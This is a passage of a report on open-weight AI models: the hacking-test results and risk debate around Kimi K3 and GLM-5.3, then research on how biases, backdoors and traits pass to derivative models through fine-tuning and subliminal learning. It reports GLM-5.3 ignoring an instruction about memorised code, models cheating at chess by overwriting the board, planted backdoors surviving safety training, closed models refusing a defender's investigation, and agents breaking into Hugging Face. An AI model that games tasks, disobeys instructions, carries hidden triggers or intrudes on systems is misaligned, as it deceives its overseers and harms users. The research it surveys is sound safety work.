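### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 caught up unevenly. Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. It was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when the weights came out, but AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had tested its hacking skills before then and found a much wider gap.

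*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies mainly on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent security holes in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model starts from a known hole and tries to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
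|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Holes where the model could run any code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step in "The Last Ones" | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had judged to be probably the best open model in that area when it came out, but it was far worse than the leading closed models. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks, but it had no confirmed successes on the hardest set of tasks.

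Distillation might explain the uneven results. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so anyone who distilled Fable would collect many examples of ordinary programming but very few examples of hacking.

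The timing makes this less convincing. Raschka dates Fable 5's release to 9 June, so Moonshot had about five weeks to use its outputs before announcing Kimi K3, although it could have used older Claude models earlier. The usual lag between closed and open models could also explain the weak hacking scores. Closed models' hacking skills jumped in April, three months before Kimi K3, and AISI usually found a lag of 4 to 7 months in this field.

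The comparison also overstates the difference for an ordinary user. The two institutes switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, which the public can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so a criminal might get more help from it than from the stronger closed models.

### What an open model costs to run

Most people who use a large open model have someone else run it. In August 2026, Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). According to Cloutier and colleagues, this was twice the volume OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March.

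Price is a large part of open models' appeal. AISI compared developers' advertised prices for each open model and the older closed model that it roughly matched on short tasks.

| Models compared | Simulated attack of 100 million tokens | Average short task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

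The last column covers only tasks that both models solved every time, so it leaves out harder ones, where the open model might need many attempts or fail. V4-Pro also made less progress in the simulated attack for its $1.19. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so the real computing costs may differ from the advertised prices.

A low price can partly make up for unreliability. If a model completes an attack in one run out of ten, and the runs are independent, ten runs give a 65% chance of at least one success. In a real network the failed runs might alert the defenders, but "The Last Ones" has no defenders.

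Prices are also falling for closed models. Epoch AI found that the price per token for the same level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Customers of closed models would therefore get part of the saving an open model offers by waiting.

Lambert notes that many organisations set up an open model once, find that it works well enough, and never replace it. The systems in use can therefore be much older than the best open weights, even when access to newer models is cheap.

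### Who can run it at home

Some users want to run a model on their own machine, for privacy or to avoid a hosting company's rules. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier. One of these, EXAONE 4.0 32B, which LG AI Research released in July 2025, scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science questions. The first closed model in Epoch's data to do at least as well was OpenAI's o1, which scored 75% in December 2024, so the lag was a little over seven months. Epoch cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

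The lag of 6 to 12 months covers the whole time from the closed model to the home computer, including the time open developers need to catch up. But it applies to small open models, and the largest open model has a shorter lag only for people who can run it. The models in Epoch's comparison had at most about 33 billion weights. At 4 bits each, a common level of compression, those weights take up about 17 gigabytes and fit on a graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 1,400 gigabytes at the same compression and fill 44 such cards.

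Hosting companies can offer large models cheaply partly because many of these models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, has 235 billion weights but uses 22 billion of them for each token. It needs about as much computation per token as a much smaller model, but the machine still has to keep all 235 billion weights in memory. A host spreads the cost of that memory over thousands of customers, while someone running the model alone pays for all of it.

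Anyone can download the largest open models, but only organisations that own or rent data-centre hardware can run them independently. Export controls on chips narrow that group further. Everyone else depends on a hosting provider, which can keep records and refuse customers much as a closed developer can, although a refused customer can run the same weights through another provider.

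## What did the open release of GLM-5.3 change?

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August 2026. This let people outside the big laboratories download a model that built working attacks almost as often as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders in April. Several testers measured the jump in skill and broadly agree on its size. There is much less evidence about how attackers and defenders have used the model since.

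### The starting point

Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, came out on 16 June and also caused alarm. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers worried about hacking skills becoming much cheaper and easier to get.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the best baseline for GLM-5.3. The US centre downloaded GLM-5.2's weights, ran them on its own servers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. On ExploitBench, the test of 41 known security holes in Chrome's JavaScript software, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. On 285 difficult security puzzles, it scored 39.3%, while the three closed models scored between 48% and 71%. Like its British counterpart, CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to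 those of Opus 4.6.

The assessment also gave a reason to check Z.ai's claims. Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI keeps private.

### Announcement, delay and release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and trained it further on longer and more varied tasks. Some of these tasks rewarded the model for finding security flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai wanted a model that was good at finding flaws but had not planned for it to improve so much at exploiting them.

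The company said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to finish its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. In the meantime, launch partners would get access, and only verified users would get the most sensitive security functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

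Z.ai's main argument for releasing the weights was that open-source developers and smaller security teams should be able to defend themselves with tools comparable to Anthropic's Mythos, without depending on a few closed providers. Anthropic offers Mythos only to organisations it has vetted. On X, Z.ai wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield". According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. Its checks on verified users therefore apply only to its own service.

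The delay may also have had a commercial purpose. In the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), co-host Florian Brand remarks that developers increasingly keep a few weeks of exclusive access before they release a model's weights. Z.ai sold GLM-5.3 through subscriptions and an API during the two-week delay, when it was the model's only seller. This doesn't make the safety reasons insincere, but the delay cost Z.ai less than it appeared to.

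### What the testers found

In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 was better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws in source code and confirm that they are real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, far below Mythos 5's 78%. When Z.ai timed both models on building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. The extra four hours added only 25 tasks for GLM-5.3 and 66 for Mythos 5, which suggests that GLM-5.3 ran out of tasks it could solve much sooner.

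In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity work so far and estimated that the model was about four months behind the leading US systems.

Anthropic followed on 29 September. In its tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (Blanco, 2026). That difference could easily be chance. Z.ai's own figures put GLM-5.3 well behind Anthropic, but Z.ai compared it with Mythos 5, which is newer and stronger than Mythos Preview, the April model Anthropic used. News coverage often shortened both names to "Mythos", which made GLM-5.3 sound closer to the frontier than it was.

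The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer operations. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out interdependent steps, and recover from failures. It completed three scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that the tests were not identical. Counting a scenario as completed after a single success is also a generous standard, because an attacker on a real network may not get a second try.

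Irregular also found a weakness in tests of flaw-finding. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. A model that remembers the original code can spot what the tester changed, but that memory doesn't help it find a real flaw that was already in the original. Irregular had seen closed models draw on remembered code too. When Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output remembered code, the model repeatedly did so anyway.

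Japan's AI Safety Institute published the most detailed of these tests on 30 October, after nearly underestimating GLM-5.3. On 2 October it had reported, from tests of GLM-5.2, that the ability to build advanced attacks had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that when the institute repeated the tests with GLM-5.3, the new model at first scored 0.61 out of 16 on ExploitBench, well below its predecessor. The institute read the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks. It changed three settings, mainly to do with returning the model's earlier reasoning to it, and the score rose to 8.34 when it ran the test again. The institute could not tell which setting had made the difference.

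In the corrected run, GLM-5.3 reached the most serious stage, where an attacker controls what the program does next, on 8 of the 41 vulnerabilities. GLM-5.2 reached it on none and Opus 4.8 on one. The table shows the scores from all three groups that ran ExploitBench on both GLM models.

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Closed model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (July and September) | 21.4% | About 61% | Mythos Preview, 57.2% |
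| Z.ai (August) | 24.4% | 54.4% | Mythos 5, 78.0% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute (October) | 21.0% | 52.1% | Opus 4.8, 32.6% |

CAISI gave GLM-5.3 three tries at each task and counted the best one, which partly explains why CAISI's figure is higher. Even so, all three testers found that the score at least doubled between June and August, and this time testing supported Z.ai's own number. Testers also found that the model's safeguards were weak.

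The Japanese institute warns against reading too much into its score. It ran the JavaScript software on its own, without the other protections of a real browser, so success in the test does not amount to breaking into a browser. The vulnerabilities were also already known, and GLM-5.3 may have seen descriptions of them, or finished attacks, during training. But as the institute's own first run illustrates, a low score under one set of conditions doesn't prove that a model lacks the skill, because people who download it can give it whatever tools and information they like.

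### What defenders gained

Alongside the announcement, Z.ai reported 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, an average of about nine per project. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) says that they included flaws in operating systems, browsers and network protocols, some of them about 40 years old. Z.ai did the work with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security companies, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). (Zhipu is Z.ai's Chinese name.)

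Reports differ on how serious the flaws were. SC Media counts 1,097 of medium to high severity, while Axios reports more than 1,000 that were high or critical. Axios also credits Z.ai's "GLM models" with finding the flaws, so GLM-5.3 may not have found all of them.

Large counts of flaws deserve some scepticism. noze's *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026) points out that in the original CyberGym research, 759 crashes yielded only 9 confirmed new flaws after people reviewed them. Z.ai's figure is supposed to count verified flaws, which would make it far more impressive than a count of crashes.

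Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until maintainers fix it and users install the fix. Z.ai opened a disclosure site on 14 August, and started a programme called Open Source Shield to audit selected projects and give their maintainers access to its models. Neither Axios nor SC Media reports how many of the 2,436 flaws had been fixed.

These discoveries are also weak evidence for releasing weights, because Z.ai and its partners made them before the weights were public. A closed model with a partner programme could have produced the same list. Anthropic ran such a programme, Project Glasswing, which gave trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that its participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

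The open release matters more to defenders who would never be invited into a partner programme, who can't send confidential code to another company, or whose requests closed models refuse. Closed models refused Hugging Face's requests in July, when it was investigating the break-in on its systems, and it used GLM-5.2 instead. Because the older model was enough, this case shows what open weights can do for a defender but not what GLM-5.3 added. Outside researchers have since used GLM-5.3 itself. Epoch AI, for example, used it to find a way to steal files from Firefox users' computers.

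The Japanese institute suggests that defenders could also use open-weight models to decide which flaws to fix first. Security teams cannot fix every known flaw at once, so they rank flaws by technical severity and by signs that attackers are exploiting them. The institute proposes adding evidence of which flaws an open-weight model can already exploit. A team would check whether it runs the affected version and whether outsiders can reach that software, and then decide how soon to act. The institute has not yet tested whether this leads to better decisions.

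### The dispute over the danger

Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, conclude that GLM-5.3's poor safeguards "significantly increase" the hacking capabilities available to malicious people, but add that defenders can benefit too. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given a similar warning about open-weight models three days after the announcement.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, disagreed in a post of 6 October called *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. Lambert accepted that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview so alarming, but saw little public evidence that much had changed more than a month after the weights came out. By then nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights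 in April. Lambert thought such a release would have sped up an existing rise in attacks rather than caused a sudden change.

A run of incidents that people called "Black October" followed two weeks later. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reported two critical, unpatched flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), a summary written by AI agents, lists many more incidents. GitLab, a service for storing and managing code, disclosed a maximum-severity flaw that had been in its software since 2014. Someone published a version of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to AI models, that contained a password stealer. Microsoft blamed a China-aligned group for an attack on the Microsoft 365 accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. In some cases, the intruders gained privileged access in under three hours.

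None of this establishes a role for GLM-5.3. The group that Microsoft named had used ARTEX, an open framework for running AI agents that test a network's security. The framework organises the agents' work but is separate from the model they run on, so the attribution doesn't identify the model. That month, according to Le Fil IA, a researcher also said that Claude, a closed model, broke the trivially weak keys of an Indian certificate authority in a single request.

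In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited an earlier post on 30 October. Lambert largely stood by the post but was nervous about it, admitted to not being a security expert, and no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word. Lambert now expected the whole software industry to be forced into an expensive new way of working. The earlier post had accused people who feared open models of making a prediction that events could prove wrong, that the models would cripple computer infrastructure. But Lambert's own prediction of "fine" can cover anything from a quiet autumn to an industry-wide emergency that people eventually get through, so October could hardly have refuted it.

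Most of the companies in this dispute would profit from winning it. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and lose business when customers switch to a cheaper model that anyone can host. Brockman's warning also came weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Z.ai had $105 million in revenue in 2025 but was worth about $65 billion by mid-July 2026, up from $7 billion at its stock-market listing in January. KrASIA links the rise in Z.ai's shares to excitement that GLM-5.2 was getting closer to the leading US models, so the company gains from headlines that compare it with Anthropic. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to develop more open models. Nvidia sells the chips that these models run on, and does better if many organisations run models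 than if a few do.

These interests are a reason to prefer measurements from people with nothing to sell. CAISI and the Japanese institute are the closest to disinterested, although CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China and was considering how to regulate open models. Both institutes support Anthropic's account of what the model can do, but neither has measured how many attacks the release caused, which is what Anthropic and Lambert really disagree about.

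### What the release added

The marginal risk of GLM-5.3, meaning the risk beyond what other tools already allowed, depends on which tools it is compared with. Compared with earlier open-weight models, it adds a lot of risk. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart found that Kimi K3 could not run arbitrary code through any of ExploitBench's 41 vulnerabilities. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.2 could not either, but GLM-5.3 did so through seven.

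The open release of GLM-5.3 let people use attack capabilities that closed models already had, without needing a developer's approval. Mythos 5 is better at attacks, but Anthropic chooses who may use it, so the release of GLM-5.3 mattered most to people whom closed developers would turn away.

Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this privacy is the main danger. In Saxe's view, no single difficult task, such as building an attack, holds most criminal groups back, so they would gain more from agents that help with every stage of their work and that no outside company can observe. If Saxe is right, tests like ExploitBench measure the less important part of the problem, and much of the harm became possible in June with GLM-5.2. Attackers were using open tools before GLM-5.3's weights came out. In the week of the announcement, researchers at the security company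 Dream reported that somebody had used open-source AI agents to attack Taiwan's government.

The Japanese institute estimated that running GLM-5.3 on all 41 holes would cost about $679 in usage fees, or roughly $85 for each hole on which it reached the most serious stage. That is very little for an organised group, but it is the price of a hosted service, where the host can keep records. Running the model privately requires expensive hardware, although the institute mentions reports of attackers installing open-weight models on hijacked cloud computers.

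GLM-5.3 probably helped capable criminal groups and smaller states most, because they know how to run an operation but could not previously get a comparable model. Leading states probably gained less, since they have their own experts and other ways to get the same capability. Complete amateurs probably also gained less, because the model finished only three of 13 scenarios and they would struggle to get it back on track when it failed. This ranking is an inference from the test results, as none of the testers measured how much the model helps actual people.

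The added danger may also be temporary. If another developer would have released an equally capable open model six months later, Z.ai only brought the danger forward by six months. Those months still matter, because defenders could have used them to find and repair flaws. Mythos Preview's restricted release gave its chosen defenders a head start of about 20 weeks before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, and a later release would have extended it.

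### What would settle the question

The capability tests show that GLM-5.3 can turn known flaws into working attacks much more often than earlier open models, and that it occasionally completes a long operation. They don't measure how often people use it this way. In a real attack, somebody must also choose a target, deliver the attack, and avoid the defenders. Lambert makes this point about Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, in which the attacker still had to get the victim to visit a particular website.

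How much the lack of known attacks proves depends on how likely people would be to notice them. Suppose someone thinks, before looking, that there is a 50% chance that the release caused a serious rise in attacks. If investigators had only a 20% chance of publicly tracing such a rise to GLM-5.3 within six weeks, then hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to 44%. If the chance was 90%, hearing nothing should lower it to about 9%. (These percentages are invented.)

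The higher figure suits a disaster such as the collapse of a country's payment system, which people would notice at once and investigate thoroughly. Lambert's observation is therefore decent evidence that GLM-5.3 did not cause a catastrophe in its first weeks. The lower figure is more realistic for theft and spying, because victims may not discover an intrusion for months and intruders rarely reveal which model they used. Anthropic could describe attacks carried out with Claude partly because it runs the service the attackers used, whereas Z.ai cannot see what people do with downloaded copies of its model.

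A rise in disclosed flaws, like the one in October, is also ambiguous because defenders who search harder produce the same rise as attackers do. Much of it could come from the repair work that supporters of open models hope for.

Researchers could measure the marginal risk far more directly than ExploitBench does by giving teams of different skill levels the same attack to carry out on a test network and comparing their results. Some teams would have GLM-5.3, some GLM-5.2, and some only the closed models and tools that anyone can get. Investigators who respond to break-ins could also record which models they find on attackers' machines, and researchers could check whether attackers began exploiting newly announced flaws faster after late August. That last comparison would be hard to interpret alone because closed models were improving at the same time.

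The most useful measures of the benefits would be how many of Z.ai's 2,436 flaws maintainers have repaired and how many flaws small teams outside any partner programme have found and fixed with the downloaded model. Companies that host GLM-5.3 could also publish how many customers they have cut off for attempted attacks. Their records would miss everyone who runs the model privately, but they would give a minimum for the number of users who have attempted attacks.

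## How do flaws in a base model pass to models built on it?

Anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can build on it, just as Z.ai built it on the base model of GLM-5.2. A derivative model inherits flaws as well as skills because it starts as a copy of its base model's weights, and fine-tuning changes only part of the model's behavior. Traits can also pass through training data. A model fine-tuned on another model's output can pick up a trait that the output never mentions, most readily when both models have the same base.

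### Why fine-tuning leaves flaws in place

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights only to reduce the model's errors on the new examples. A flaw that the examples never bring out causes no error, so fine-tuning makes no adjustment to correct it. If a firm fine-tunes a model on insurance letters, the model will probably keep its mistakes about malaria for the same reason it will keep most of its French.

One common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), limits the change further. As Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain, it freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to add to them:

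*W = W₀ + (α/r)BA*

W₀ is the table of original weights, and B and A are two narrower tables that training fills in. Their width, r, is called the rank, and α sets the size of the correction. A square table with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million weights, while a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 adjustable numbers, or 0.4% as many. That can still change a model's behaviour a great deal, but W₀ stays unchanged, with whatever flaws it had.

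Syla and Li (2026) give a more general account in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, notes from a lecture at MIT. They treat the probability of an answer as depending on two lists of numbers, one for the model's standing instructions and one for the question and answer together. Their working hypothesis is that fine-tuning mostly shifts the list for the instructions, as a new system prompt would, and hardly changes the lists for questions and answers. This probably fits light fine-tuning better than months of further training.

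The hypothesis would also explain why narrow training sometimes has broad effects. Syla and Li describe a model that gave more harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming after researchers fine-tuned it to write insecure code. On their account, the training strengthened a malicious tendency that the base model already had. A derivative can therefore inherit a flaw that was too weak to notice in the original.

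### Biases, omissions and planted behaviour

The older evidence on inherited bias comes from image models. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman et al., 2022) found that biases tended to survive fine-tuning even when the new data did not contain them. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) also found that models inherit bias, both when the base model had learned a false link with a sensitive attribute such as gender and when its training data had too few examples of some group. But fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct the bias, often with almost no loss in performance.

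These results are compatible because training on data without a bias may do little to penalize it, while data chosen to contradict the bias turns biased answers into errors. But this remedy depends on somebody knowing about the bias, and Salman and colleagues warned that public base models probably have many undocumented biases.

Omissions are even easier to miss. Suppose a developer trains a model to avoid questions about a political massacre, and a firm fine-tunes the model on customer emails. None of the emails mentions the massacre, so the model keeps avoiding the subject, and the firm may find out only when a customer asks. The firm could add examples of frank answers to its fine-tuning data. If the developer also left the massacre out of the original training data, the firm would have to supply the facts too.

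People can also plant flaws deliberately. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Syla and Li cite earlier research in which planted behaviour survived later safety training. It probably survived because safety training corrects only the answers a model gives during that training, when the trigger may never appear.

Derivatives also inherit weakness to manipulative inputs. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that weaknesses discovered in a public base model carry over more readily to its derivatives than to unrelated models. They also proposed a defence.

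### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning. *Nature* published a later version of their paper in 2026.

In the basic experiment, a researcher gives a teacher model a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then asks it to continue short lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researcher fine-tunes a student on the remaining lists. The student is a copy of the same model without the system prompt, and the word "cat" doesn't appear in its fine-tuning data. Afterwards, the researcher asks the student to name its favourite animal.

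Nief and colleagues ran this experiment with 10,000 lists of numbers and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, then asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. At the best LoRA setting, a student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned them in 50.4%. Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and it also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

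Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested traits that matter more than a love of wolves, which is harmless and easy to produce with a system prompt. They trained a teacher model to count the letters in a phrase, had it answer ordinary instructions, and removed anything about counting or spelling from the resulting data. A student trained on the remaining answers counted correctly 59.8% of the time, up from 27.3%. A control student, trained on answers from an ordinary copy of the model, did not improve.

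They also planted a backdoor that made a teacher answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on its number lists answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none of the others. In a third experiment, the teacher cheated at a chess game that a model can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

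The students in the chess experiment and the main backdoor experiment learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain far more information than the finished text. When a student saw only the text, transferring the backdoor took 4.5 million number lists instead of 90,000, and the rate of French answers peaked at 17%. Anyone with a model's weights can compute its next-token probabilities in full, so open-weight teachers make it easy to use the more effective training method.

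### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that accounts for part of the effect. Suppose that teacher and student start with identical weights, and that the teacher takes one small training step towards its trait, which changes its weights by Δ_T. Its output on any input then changes by about JΔ_T, where J records how strongly each output depends on each weight. The student now takes a small step to bring its own output on that input closer to the teacher's. If the training program measures the gap by squared error, the student's step is

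*Δ_S = εJᵀJΔ_T*

where ε is a small positive number. The overlap between the two steps is ε‖JΔ_T‖², a square multiplied by a positive number, so it can't be negative. Whatever the input, the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at right angles to it. The teacher's step was the one that strengthened the trait, so to a first approximation the student's step strengthens the trait too or leaves it unchanged.

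A hypothetical model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why the starting point matters. Let its score for owls be *a* and its output be *a × b*. Teacher and student both start with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, so both output 1. Training on owls raises the teacher's *a* to 1.2, so its output rises to 1.2. Training the student only to output 1.2 raises both its weights to about 1.1, so its owl score rises too. A student that starts with *a* = −1 and *b* = −1 also outputs 1 at first, but training it to output 1.2 moves both weights to about −1.1, so its owl score falls.

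The theorem covers only one small training step, whereas real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) followed a whole training run in a small image model. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits using ten of its outputs. The student started with the same weights, saw only random noise, and learned to match three other teacher outputs that had nothing to do with digits. It still recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

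In 78% of training steps, the student's update pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. The two directions were nearly at right angles, but the small overlaps accumulated. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part of each update, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the three other outputs as well as before.

How much passes also depends on how far the teacher has moved and which outputs the student copies. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, found that transfer weakened once training had carried the teacher too far from the shared start. They also trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals, then let students copy only the teachers' answers about handwritten digits. A narrow ordinary network passed on about 41% of the confusion, and two networks of a type designed for images passed on almost none. (Quantum networks, the paper's main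 subject, passed on 95%.)

In language models, the trait seems to pass mainly as a shift in the model's internal activity. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) showed that telling a model to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal calculations. Students trained on the teacher's number lists acquired a similar vector. When Blank and colleagues cancelled the vector in the teacher while it wrote the lists, the students picked up almost none of the trait. The preference also did not transfer for animals whose vectors could not change the model's stated preference, such as giraffes and frogs.

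The vector is only part of the explanation. Dubiński and colleagues trained a vector directly on letter counting, and it reached 48.8% accuracy, well short of their best student. When the correct answer was above ten, the highest count in its training, the vector got none right, while the student got 11%.

Much of the signal in the lists seems to come from accidental quirks in the weights, which a student can pick up only if it has the same quirks. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether the lists carry meaning that people overlook. For example, a cat-loving model might write more nines because cats have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. Noise should weaken a link based on meaning, but the students' preferences shifted 1.9 times as much as without noise in Google's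 Gemma and 1.3 times as much in Llama.

### When the base models differ

If that explanation is right, transfer between different base models should be weak, and most experiments have found that it is. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano on answers from their counting teacher, a Qwen model. Nemotron scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for the control. It could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

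*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that transfer between models built on different bases is weaker but still sometimes happens. The team used small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families, whose developers had published enough to let them separate the possible causes. One set of released Pythia models was supposed to have different starting weights (the random values a base model has before any training) but turned out not to, so the team trained two new models.

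| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

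The controls were students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The rise is in the probability that a student names the teacher's favourite animal. Even in the bottom rows, more students beat the controls than chance can explain. The typical rise there is tiny, although it was 61 points in one run with different starting weights and data order. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that the student's general command of language suffered, which a company would normally notice.

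Tang and colleagues saw more consistent transfer when the student wrote the text itself and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, a method that developers increasingly use. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But this transfer was less hidden than transfer through number lists, because the student also learned from the teacher's probabilities for animal names. When the experiment left those names out, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

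### From the laboratory to products

Open-weight models make it common for a teacher and student to share a base, which is the main condition for subliminal learning. A firm meets this condition when it fine-tunes GLM-5.3 on text written by another GLM-5.3 derivative. A developer that trains its own base model on Claude's answers mostly does not, although its model can still learn any opinion or mistake visible in those answers. Outsiders can build a teacher and student from the same closed model only through its developer's fine-tuning service, as Cloud and colleagues did with GPT-4.1.

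Even with a shared base, the effect can be fragile. The Qwen student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers had the same system prompt during training and testing. Without that prompt, the figure dropped to 12.9%. Nief and colleagues, like Blank and colleagues, saw the effect disappear when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA. But Tang and colleagues got transfer that way in a small model, so full fine-tuning isn't a dependable defence. Transfer under full fine-tuning seems to need a well-chosen learning rate and far more examples.

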